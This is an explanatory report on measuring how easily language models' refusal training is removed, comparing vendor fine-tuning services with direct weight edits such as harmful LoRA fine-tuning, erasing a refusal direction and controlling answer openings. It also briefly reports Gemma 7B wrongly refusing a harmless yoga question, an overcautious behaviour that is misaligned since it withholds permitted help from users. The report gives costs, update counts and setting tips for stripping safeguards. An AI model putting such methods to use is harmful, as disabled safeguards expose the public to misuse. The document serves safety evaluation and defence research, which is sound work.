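# Testing how easily a model's safety training can be removed: vendor fine-tuning services compared with direct changes to the weights

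## What is being measured when someone tries to remove a model's safety training?

A large language model is a program that writes text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model to predict a vast body of text. They then train it to follow instructions and behave acceptably, using far fewer examples and people's ratings of its answers. This later stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, such as for help with a fraud or a weapon. Refusal training changes the same weights that hold the model's other abilities, rather than adding a separate filter, so later training can change them again.

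Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. Most people use it for ordinary purposes, such as getting answers in a company's house style or making a tutor for one school subject. But it can also make a model stop refusing harmful requests, and outside evaluators, including governments and armed forces, want to know how easily. An evaluator who has the weights can change them directly. If the developer keeps the weights secret, the evaluator may have only a fine-tuning service, where the customer uploads examples and the vendor trains the model on them. The customer can use the new model but never receives its weights. The vendor also screens the examples and fixes most of the training settings. Both methods produce the same kind of number, the share of harmful requests the model answers after a given amount of fine-tuning, so readers can easily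 take one as an estimate of the other.

### Why fine-tuning can overwrite refusals

Each fine-tuning example pairs a prompt with a target answer. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, which covered both routes, write the goal of the training as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the original weights and Δθ for the change to them. There are *m* examples. In example *i*, *s* is the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), *u* is the user's message and *a* is the target answer. The altered model gives that answer probability *p*. The negative logarithm of *p* is near zero when *p* is near one and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so minimising the sum means choosing the weight change that makes the target answers as probable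 as possible. The training program does this in many small steps, called updates, each computed from a batch of examples.

The formula has no term for safety. The same training strengthens refusals if the examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and weakens them if the examples pair those requests with compliant answers. The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so making compliant answers more likely leaves less probability for refusals.

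That accounts for the requests in the training set, but not for why refusals also collapse on requests the model never saw in fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues observed this with as few as ten examples, whereas safety training uses thousands or millions. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals in their tests, though less. They suggest two possible explanations for the harmless case: networks can forget earlier training when they learn something new, and helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so training for one can weaken the other. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) proposes a mechanism that could explain the effect of both harmful and harmless examples. It suggests that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's output, where the model starts either to apologize or to answer, so fine-tuning has little to overwrite. In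 support, the paper reports that safety training persisted better when the fine-tuning objective limited changes to the opening tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way, though it relies on the 2024 paper for the claim.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and for a big model that takes a great deal of memory. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the usual cheap alternative. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and add to it the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with

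$$W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, B is *d* by *r* and A is *r* by *k*, where the rank *r* is small. Training changes only B and A. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, as in GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA with *r* = 2 adjusts 49,152. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and in one configuration it shrank the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. As *r* grows, LoRA approaches full fine-tuning. Keeping W₀ fixed does not protect refusals, because the model runs on the sum W₀ + BA, and a small added matrix can cancel what W₀ contains.

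### Levels of access

An evaluator's options depend on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes four levels of access, using terms borrowed from software testing and extended. With black-box access, an auditor writes inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as token probabilities or some of the activations (the intermediate values the network computes). De facto white-box access lets the auditor run arbitrary processes on the model through an interface but not copy the weights. White-box access is full access, including to the weights. The table compares a restricted fine-tuning service with these four levels.

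| Access | Query the model | Read its internals | Fine-tune it | Copy the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Yes | No | No | No |
| Grey-box | Yes | In part | No | No |
| Restricted fine-tuning service | Yes | No | Only by the vendor's method, on examples that pass its screening | No |
| De facto white-box | Yes | Yes, through an interface | Yes | No |
| White-box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

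A fine-tuning service fits badly on this ladder because it lets a customer change the weights without seeing inside the model. Casper and colleagues include fine-tuning only at the de facto white-box level and above. They cite OpenAI's fine-tuning interface for GPT-3.5 as an example of running an algorithm on hidden weights, but add that flexible access would require more customisable interfaces. De facto white-box access lets an auditor run any process on the model, whereas a fine-tuning service runs only one. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, the only setting they could control was the number of epochs (passes through the data).

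Other papers classify fine-tuning differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list "unfiltered fine-tuning" on custom data as grey-box access and reserve the white-box level for evaluators who can also specify the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. A service that screens data does not meet even their grey-box description. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes custom fine-tuning as "outside-the-box" access, a category that Casper and colleagues had introduced for documents, code and other context. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) calls an attacker who has only a vendor-run fine-tuning interface "black box". The same service could therefore be given almost any of the access labels. The most accurate short description is probably black-box access plus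 a limited ability to alter the weights, and a test report is more informative if it states which examples the vendor accepts, which algorithm it runs and which settings the customer may choose.

### Removability as a least cost

"How easily" needs a definition before anyone can measure it. Removability is the least cost, in examples, computing and skill, at which refusals fall below a set level while the model stays capable. In symbols:

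$$R(\mathcal{P}) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \text{cost}(P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(P(\theta)) \ge h, \quad C(P(\theta)) \ge (1-\delta)\,C(\theta)$$

P is one procedure, made up of a dataset, a training method and its settings. The set 𝒫 contains every procedure open to the attacker, and P(θ) is the resulting model. H is the harmfulness rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the judge scores the model's answer as fully harmful, and *h* is the rate that counts as removal. C is a score on a capability benchmark, and δ is the largest loss of capability that the tester will tolerate. If no procedure in 𝒫 can reach *h* while keeping the loss of capability within δ, R is infinite. A low R means that the safeguards are easy to remove.

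Versions of this idea appear throughout research on tamper resistance, the ability of a safeguard to survive deliberate changes to the weights. *Representation Noising* (2024) states the defender's aim as maximising the minimum number of training steps a successful attack needs. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* distinguishes strong resistance, where harmfulness never crosses the threshold however long the attacker trains, from weak resistance, where crossing it takes more steps than the attacker can run. The closest formal match is in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), which counts the updates until the model's error on the attack data falls to a set threshold, takes the smallest count over a family of attacks, and allows for a limit on lost usefulness.

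Only attacks that cost much less than training the original model are worth considering, because someone able to spend a large fraction of that amount could train their own model without safeguards instead. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume an attacker with limited computing, enough for roughly 500 fine-tuning steps.

Counting steps is convenient but leaves out the work of collecting data, supplying hardware and finding settings that work. In *TamperBench*, a benchmark for attacks on models with public weights, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried 40 configurations for most pairings of a model with an attack and kept the most harmful result that met their capability condition. The winning run may take little compute, but an attacker who does not know its settings in advance also has to search for them.

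The minimum sign is the hardest part to apply in practice because nobody can try every procedure. A test finds the successful procedure that took the least effort among those tried, and the true minimum may be much lower. Hossain and colleagues, citing a 2025 review led by Stephen Casper, note that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best last for several hundred.

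Rosati and colleagues showed how misleading a single procedure can be. They took two versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered to remove harmful material. In each version they rescaled two groups of weights so that the changes cancelled out and the model's outputs stayed the same. Then they fine-tuned on a set of biosecurity questions. Without rescaling, the unfiltered model took a median of 125 updates to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions and the filtered model took 150, which looks like a modest benefit from filtering. With rescaling, the unfiltered model could be made to take 225 updates and the filtered one 125, reversing the order even though neither model's behavior before fine-tuning had changed. The experiment used three random seeds and tested how quickly the models learned knowledge, not how quickly they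 stopped refusing requests. Still, the same problem affects any count of training steps, because the count depends on both the model and the procedure, and only the minimum over many procedures comes close to describing the model.

### Why a fall in refusals is not enough

The definition of successful tampering needs a capability floor because a model can stop refusing requests and also become useless to an attacker. A model with random weights is the extreme case, and fine-tuning with extreme settings can push a real model some way towards it. When Hossain and colleagues used full fine-tuning to maximise harmfulness alone, Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. It scored as harmful but had lost most of the ability that would make it dangerous. They therefore count a model as successfully tampered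 with only if it complies with harmful requests more often and keeps most of its capability. Their main comparison allows a relative loss of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro, so a model that starts at 59% must score at least about 53%.

Lost capability can also make a defence look better than it is. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a "safeguard" which overwrites the weights with noise would resist tampering very well. Their own method, TAR, showed a milder form of this problem when Hossain and colleagues tested a released TAR model. Before any attack, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the undefended model. About eight percentage points of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. A capability floor set relative to the defended model would be almost useless here, since a model that has already lost most of its ability has little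 left to lose. Evaluators therefore also have to compare the defended model with the undefended one.

A removal test needs a set of harmful requests, a judge and a capability benchmark, and the tester must use all three before and after the attack. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. They gave the language model GPT-4 the usage policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide, and had it rate each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5. Hossain and colleagues used StrongREJECT, an automated judge that scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it is.

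These scores depend on both a model's willingness to answer harmful requests and the quality of its answers. In TamperBench, Llama 3 models with instruction training typically scored higher on harmfulness after tampering than the versions without it, although refusal rates were similar in both groups. The difference seemed to come from better answers, so a higher score need not mean that more refusals were lost. Models also start from different scores. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before tampering, so a high score afterwards is weaker evidence of removal than it would be for a model that began near zero.

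The choice of benchmark also affects whether a model crosses the threshold. Increases on StrongREJECT correlated moderately (0.54 to 0.71) with increases on three other safety benchmarks, so a model could cross the threshold on one and stay below it on another. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on each of four other capability benchmarks fell by as much in 79% to 89% of cases. A single capability benchmark is therefore a reasonable proxy but will miss some damage. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) scores accuracy, compliance and the quality of the generated text separately, which makes an incoherent model easier to spot.

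### Three quantities under one name

The definition lets us separate three quantities that people often all call "how easily the safety training comes off".

*Service removability* is the least cost at which a customer can obtain a harmful and capable model through the vendor's fine-tuning service. The set 𝒫 contains only what the vendor permits, so data screening and fixed settings count as safeguards alongside the model's refusals. Service removability describes the whole service on a particular date, because a vendor can quickly change it without changing the model's weights, for example by replacing the screening software.

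*Weight-level removability* is the lowest cost of removing the safety training for someone who holds the weights, or who can train and alter them without restriction. The vendor's checks do not apply. The available procedures now include fine-tuning with any data, settings and loss function, as well as direct edits to the weights. Adding procedures can lower the minimum cost but cannot raise it, so weight-level removability cannot exceed service removability, provided that the weight holder can reproduce what the vendor does and that the tester counts costs in the same way. The second condition matters because a vendor supplies hardware and engineering for a fee, while the holder of a very large model's weights has to obtain both.

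*Durability* is how well the trained refusals withstand further training when the procedure is held constant. Testers compare models or training methods by using the same data and settings and seeing which model keeps refusing for longer. Durability is narrower than weight-level removability. A bigger model costs more to fine-tune even if its refusals are no more durable, and refusals that survive fine-tuning may still be removed by another kind of alteration. Durability also matters where there is no attacker, because Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode refusals by accident. A durability test must also check that the model can still learn harmless tasks, because otherwise resistance to all training would be mistaken for safety. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) measures this ability to learn alongside harmfulness and retained usefulness,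 and reports a defence that slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it.

Defences differ in which of these they can improve. Hossain and colleagues separate methods that strengthen the model before release from methods that intervene during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards. The second group only works if the defender controls the process, so these methods can make an attack through a service harder. Once someone else has the weights, only changes made before release can still help, because they are part of the weights.

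## How easily is safety training removed when the weights can be changed directly?

Safety training is very easy to remove from models whose main safeguard is refusal training. Researchers have stripped refusals from public models since at least 2023, usually for between a few dollars and a few hundred dollars, and the models have mostly kept their abilities. It is less clear why so little training is enough, and whether developers can do anything before release to make safeguards last longer.

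### The falling cost of removal

Llama 2-Chat 70B was the most capable model with public weights when Meta released it in 2023, and Meta had invested heavily in its safety training. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid that training with LoRA on a single GPU for less than $200, including the cost of renting the GPU and generating the training examples. On their test of 783 harmful requests, the original model refused 744 (95%) and the altered model refused 5 (0.6%). The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went from 0.62 to 0.63, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, went from 0.82 to 0.83.

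The effect extended beyond the subjects in the training data. When Lermen and colleagues added 103 requests about copyright, which the fine-tuning examples did not cover, to the test set, the altered model still refused only 1.9% of the enlarged set. But they counted refusals rather than harmful answers. They also kept the dataset and exact method private to prevent misuse, so the number of examples needed is unknown.

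*Badllama 3* (2024) estimates that removing safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. With standard fine-tuning on one GPU, Llama 3 8B took five minutes and less than $0.50, and Llama 3 70B took 45 minutes and less than $2.50. These prices cover only GPU time, whereas the $200 in the Llama 2 experiment also paid for data, so the real drop in cost is probably smaller than it looks. The training produces a file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone can download and attach to their own copy of the model, without repeating the training.

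### Refusal as a direction inside the model

Safety training can be removed without fine-tuning. The activations in each layer of a language model form a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged these points over harmful requests and, separately, over harmless ones. The line between the two averages gives a direction, and how far an activation lies along it largely determines whether the model refuses.

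When Arditi and colleagues erased the part of every activation that lay along the direction, models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they pushed activations further along it, models refused harmless requests too. Google's Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". They found such a direction in all 13 chat models they examined, which came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights.

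A small permanent edit to the weights has the same effect as erasing the direction while the model runs. The edit needs no training and no examples of harmful answers, only a few hundred requests, half harmful and half harmless. For a model with 70 billion weights, the computing costs less than $5. Alibaba's Qwen 72B answered 8.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, before the edit and 78.0% after it.

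The results for Llama 2 depended on the system prompt. The edited 70B model complied with 4.4% of the requests when given the default prompt, which contains explicit safety instructions, and 62.9% without it. Anyone who holds the weights can leave the prompt out, so the higher figure is the relevant one for an open model. A tester who kept the default prompt would have wrongly concluded that the safeguard had mostly survived.

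The edit did little damage to general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on a set of science questions, a set of mathematics problems and MMLU each changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, so the drop may come from changed behaviour rather than lost knowledge.

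The claim that a single direction controls refusal is probably too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and finds that the directions differ but share a common core. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two other relevant studies, both from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model may still represent a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing it.

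This affects how to interpret a test in which some refusals survive the edit, but it doesn't make the safeguard stronger, since erasing one direction already removes most refusals. Arditi and colleagues say their method for finding the direction is probably not the best one, so a better edit might remove the remaining refusals too.

### How much the refusals were holding back

A refusal rate gives no idea of how much dangerous knowledge lies behind the refusals. A small model that knows almost no virology is harmless on that subject whether or not it refuses. The research organisation FAR.AI built *The Safety Gap Toolkit* to measure both things together. It defines a model's effective dangerous capability, *E*, as

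$$E = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

and the safety gap as the difference in *E* between the model with its safeguards removed and the original.

The toolkit measures accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but test knowledge related to weapons and attacks. The toolkit measures compliance with about 1,100 openly harmful requests on the same three subjects. To keep the two measures separate, it counts the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer to each WMDP question, so a model that would have refused in words still gets an accuracy score.

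FAR.AI's researchers applied this to five Llama 3 models with between 1 and 405 billion weights. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests about biological weapons. After fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Removing the safety training hardly changed accuracy on the biology questions, but accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest. If both the smallest and largest models complied with 95% of requests, *E* would be about 0.52 and 0.81 respectively, compared with less than 0.05 for most of the original models.

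The gap widens with size because larger models contain more knowledge, not because their refusals are easier to remove. The same pattern appeared in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Testing only the released versions of open models is therefore misleading, since a small model and a very large one look about equally safe.

Experiments with the toolkit also revealed damage that multiple-choice tests miss. Fine-tuning on harmful examples typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions, as judged by another language model, by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Erasing the refusal direction caused almost no loss. Lermen and colleagues checked capability only with multiple-choice tests, so their stable scores do not rule out this kind of damage.

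The toolkit multiplies accuracy by compliance, so it overstates the danger if a model is worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones that stand in for them. The case study also covers only two model families. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the researchers had to fine-tune a compressed version and could not try erasing the direction.

The toolkit searches for training settings automatically, because small differences in settings can decide whether removal succeeds. *Safe LoRA* (2024) found that settings that undid Llama 2's safety training did not undo Llama 3's, even though Llama 3 was the less safe of the two before fine-tuning. Removing Llama 3's safety training took a larger learning rate (the size of each update). A tester who reused the Llama 2 settings would have wrongly concluded that Llama 3's refusals were durable, because the learning rate was too low.

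### Large models released in 2025 and 2026

Newer and larger models have not changed the result much. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its own researchers used reinforcement learning on a near-final version, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Refusals fell to nearly 0% with only mild tuning of the settings, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The researchers also note that "uncensored" versions of many other open models are already public.

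In February 2025, FAR.AI reported in *Illusory Safety* that it had removed the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 while preserving the quality of its answers. A 2026 result concerns Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, Yong and colleagues cut the model's refusals on HarmBench from 100% to 5% with $500 of fine-tuning. This is a second-hand account of a preprint, so it deserves less weight than the older results.

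The table compares the main measurements. Some teams counted refusals and others counted compliant or harmful answers, so the before-and-after figures do not all measure the same thing.

| Source and model | Data | Cost | Before | After | Capability afterwards | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues: Llama 2-Chat 70B | Withheld | Under $200, with data | 95% refused | 0.6% refused | MMLU 0.62 to 0.63 | Preprint |
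| Arditi and colleagues: Qwen 72B | Requests only, no harmful answers | Under $5 for a 70B model | 8.5% answered | 78.0% answered | MMLU 77.2 to 76.5 | Peer-reviewed (NeurIPS 2024) |
| *The Safety Gap Toolkit*: Llama 3, 1B to 405B | 51 harmful examples | – | Mostly under 5% answered | Up to 95% answered | Knowledge unchanged, answer quality lower | Preprint, marked as work in progress |
| Wallace and colleagues: gpt-oss-120b | – | – | – | Near 0% refused | GPQA maintained | Developer's own report |
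| Nexairi on Yong and colleagues: Kimi K2.5 | – | $500 | 100% refused | 5% refused | – | Preprint, reported second-hand |

The results on the newest and largest models are thus the least independently checked. Peer-reviewed work from 2026 does cover smaller models. *RefusalGuard* (2026), accepted at the Conference on Language Modeling, fine-tuned several open models on harmful examples with ordinary LoRA. Attacks then succeeded more than 70% of the time on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and refusals broke down in the same way in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper's defence largely preserves refusals but makes the models somewhat less useful. It is applied during fine-tuning, so an attacker who has the weights can leave it out.

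Altered models also circulate outside laboratories. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 CTC Sentinel article by Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism, describes a pilot test of how models respond to terrorist misuse. The test found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on open models that had been "abliterated", the popular term for having the refusal direction erased.

A removal test is only informative if the model refuses requests before the test. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*, reported on a joint British and American government assessment of another Moonshot model, published in July 2026. The model's safeguards had failed to stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations before anyone altered the weights. Fine-tuning such a model would change its refusal rate on those tasks only slightly, which a careless reader could mistake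 for evidence of durable safety training.

### Why so little training is enough

The leading explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* supports it with several experiments. On Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base version of the model, which had no safety training, start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model without safety training already continues a refusal once the answer starts with one, so safety training can succeed by teaching the opening and changing little else.

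The researchers compared the base and safety-trained models token by token on harmful answers. The two models' predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. The researchers suggest this is because ordinary training methods rarely teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not write half of a harmful answer and then a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that would be penalized.

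Fine-tuning acts directly on the weak point in safety training, the opening of the answer. The safety-trained model gives a compliant opening very low probability, so the error there is large and produces large updates. With 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The best evidence for the explanation is the experiment that limited changes to the opening tokens, because it tested the supposed cause directly. In the main comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate to 88.9%, while fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the first five tokens raised it to only 4.6%.

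The explanation is less helpful in showing how to fix the problem. The same researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. This cut the success rate of attacks that control the start of the answer from between 42% and 57% to below 5%. Harmful fine-tuning still broke the deeper safety training, although in several cases it did less damage than before. Shallow training seems to explain why refusals disappear after six updates rather than, say, sixty, but deeper training would not necessarily be permanent, because fine-tuning can change later tokens as well.

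Newer work fits this reading. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of safety training and reports that the resulting models suppress harmful text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, which makes them harder to attack by controlling the opening of the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow stronger as it writes more of a harmful answer, so the shallow part is the link between recognising harm and refusing, rather than the recognition itself.

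The weakness was still present in late 2026. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Moonshot's newest open model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the testers controlled how its answers began.

### Removing knowledge before training

Several groups have tried to build safeguards that survive changes to the weights. Most of these safeguards are added after the main training, and attackers usually undo them within several hundred steps, as the last section described. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed documents containing dangerous knowledge from the text the model learned from, so that it would have little to withhold.

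Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on filtered text. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from biology papers relevant to weapons. The stricter version removed about 8% of the documents used in the main stage of training. The milder version used a small classifier to recheck some flagged documents and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

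To measure knowledge, they used the biology part of WMDP but first removed questions that a model could answer without knowing any biology. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side and so could not compare them.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 documents about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful material. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

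O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is not very many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and an attacker who can run a hundred steps can generally run thousands. They think data is the larger obstacle. Creating WMDP and its training documents cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. That argument is plausible but untested, since nobody has measured how good the data must be for the attack to work.

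Some other attacks worked on the filtered models. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. A model that can search the web could therefore make up for much of what it never learned. Adding circuit breaking made this attack less effective, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Manipulating the activations directly also raised scores on the multiple-choice questions, but not on the version without visible options, so the models may have learned to exploit the format rather than recovered any biology. Teaching models false biology gave no clear benefit over filtering and sometimes raised the filtered models' scores.

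The number of steps needed also depends on the training data. Rosati and colleagues trained a filtered model of the same size on the test questions themselves, and it learned most of the answers within about 150 updates. This is compatible with the finding of resistance to 10,000 steps, because memorising a set of questions is much easier than learning a field, but that finding applies to only one kind of data and one kind of test.

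### Willingness and knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues' models had a lasting absence of knowledge. They had no instruction training, so they had no refusals to remove. The paper therefore doesn't show that safety training can be made durable, although it is sometimes taken as evidence of this.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another group had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and generally harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest this is because being toxic, or trying to comply with a harmful request, takes no precise knowledge, so a model can pick up the tendency from almost anything. The details of a laboratory technique, by contrast, come from a small number of documents, and a model that has never seen them cannot easily work them out.

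Refusals are easy to remove for a related reason: the model still has the underlying knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely alters the abilities themselves. Removing the wrapper makes the model willing to use what it already knows. Teaching it something it doesn't know usually takes more work.

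OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss both to remove its refusals and to make it more capable. On a set of long-form biology questions, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline, partly because it no longer refused. On debugging laboratory protocols, where refusals were not the main obstacle, it remained below the experts even after Wallace and colleagues trained it on data made for the purpose. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged the fine-tuned model to be below OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological, chemical and cyber risk. OpenAI released the weights even though fine-tuning had removed almost all the refusals, because it thought the model's underlying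 capabilities were not dangerous enough to matter.

An evaluator therefore has to report separately how much effort it takes to make the model willing and how much it takes to make it able. A harmfulness rate mostly reflects willingness, and judges can give a high score to a fluent answer that contains serious technical errors. Making the model willing is nearly all the effort misuse requires if the model's knowledge is intact, but it could be a small part if the developer filtered the training data thoroughly.

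It is still unclear how thoroughly large models' training data must be filtered. OpenAI cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets roughly in half, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Half the data is still plenty to learn from, and the two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about near-complete removal. Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cybersecurity data from its training while keeping general coding skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal cyber test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the measures, and still beat its predecessor. Nobody has independently verified those figures. If they are right, filtering lowered the score by about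 a tenth, perhaps because attackers and programmers need much of the same knowledge about software.

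## What does a vendor's fine-tuning service let an evaluator do?

An evaluator who cannot obtain a model's weights may still be able to pay the vendor to fine-tune it, but the vendor can reject the training examples or withhold the finished model. Vendors offer fine-tuning for few models, and there will be fewer after OpenAI, whose service Qi and colleagues used in 2023, stops accepting new jobs on 6 January 2027.

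### From upload to finished model

A fine-tuning job starts with a file of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI's default method, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the customer wants. OpenAI's guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500.

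The evaluator controls everything in the file, but the vendor screens it before training. According to OpenAI's companion guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the automated screening begins when the customer starts a job, not when they upload the file, so a successful upload doesn't mean the examples are acceptable. Once a file has passed, the customer can reuse it without waiting.

Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning through its Azure cloud, described a similar check in documentation from March 2025. If the training data contains harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer pays nothing. The customer gets an error message with the categories of harm, such as violence or self-harm.

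In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected a harmless file as unsafe without explaining what triggered the rejection. Nobody has verified the complaint, and customers may misjudge their own data, but an evaluator could easily end up in the same position. When a vendor rejects a file, no training happens, so the rejection is evidence about the vendor's screening but not about the model's refusals.

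The customer also picks a training method. Besides supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI has offered direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement fine-tuning. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a grader, a program that scores the model's own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's reference page *Fine Tuning* lists the settings for each method. For a supervised job, customers can now set the number of epochs, the batch size and a learning-rate multiplier, whereas in 2023 they could set only the number of epochs.

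These settings determine how many updates the training makes and how large they are:

$$U = \frac{E\,N}{B}, \qquad \eta = m\,\eta_0$$

Here *N* is the number of examples, *E* the number of epochs, *B* the batch size and *U* the number of updates. The learning rate η is the customer's multiplier *m* times the vendor's own rate, η₀. In OpenAI's worked example, ten examples, ten epochs and a batch size of one produce 100 updates, and the job takes about 15 minutes. Llama-2-7B-Chat lost most of its refusals after six updates, so a service probably allows enough updates for a removal test.

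An evaluator will find it harder to judge whether the updates are large enough, because the vendor sets η₀. If the model still refuses after a job at the default setting, η may simply have been too small, as it was for Llama 3 at Llama 2's settings. The vendor could also change η₀ between two tests, and the same multiplier would then produce different training.

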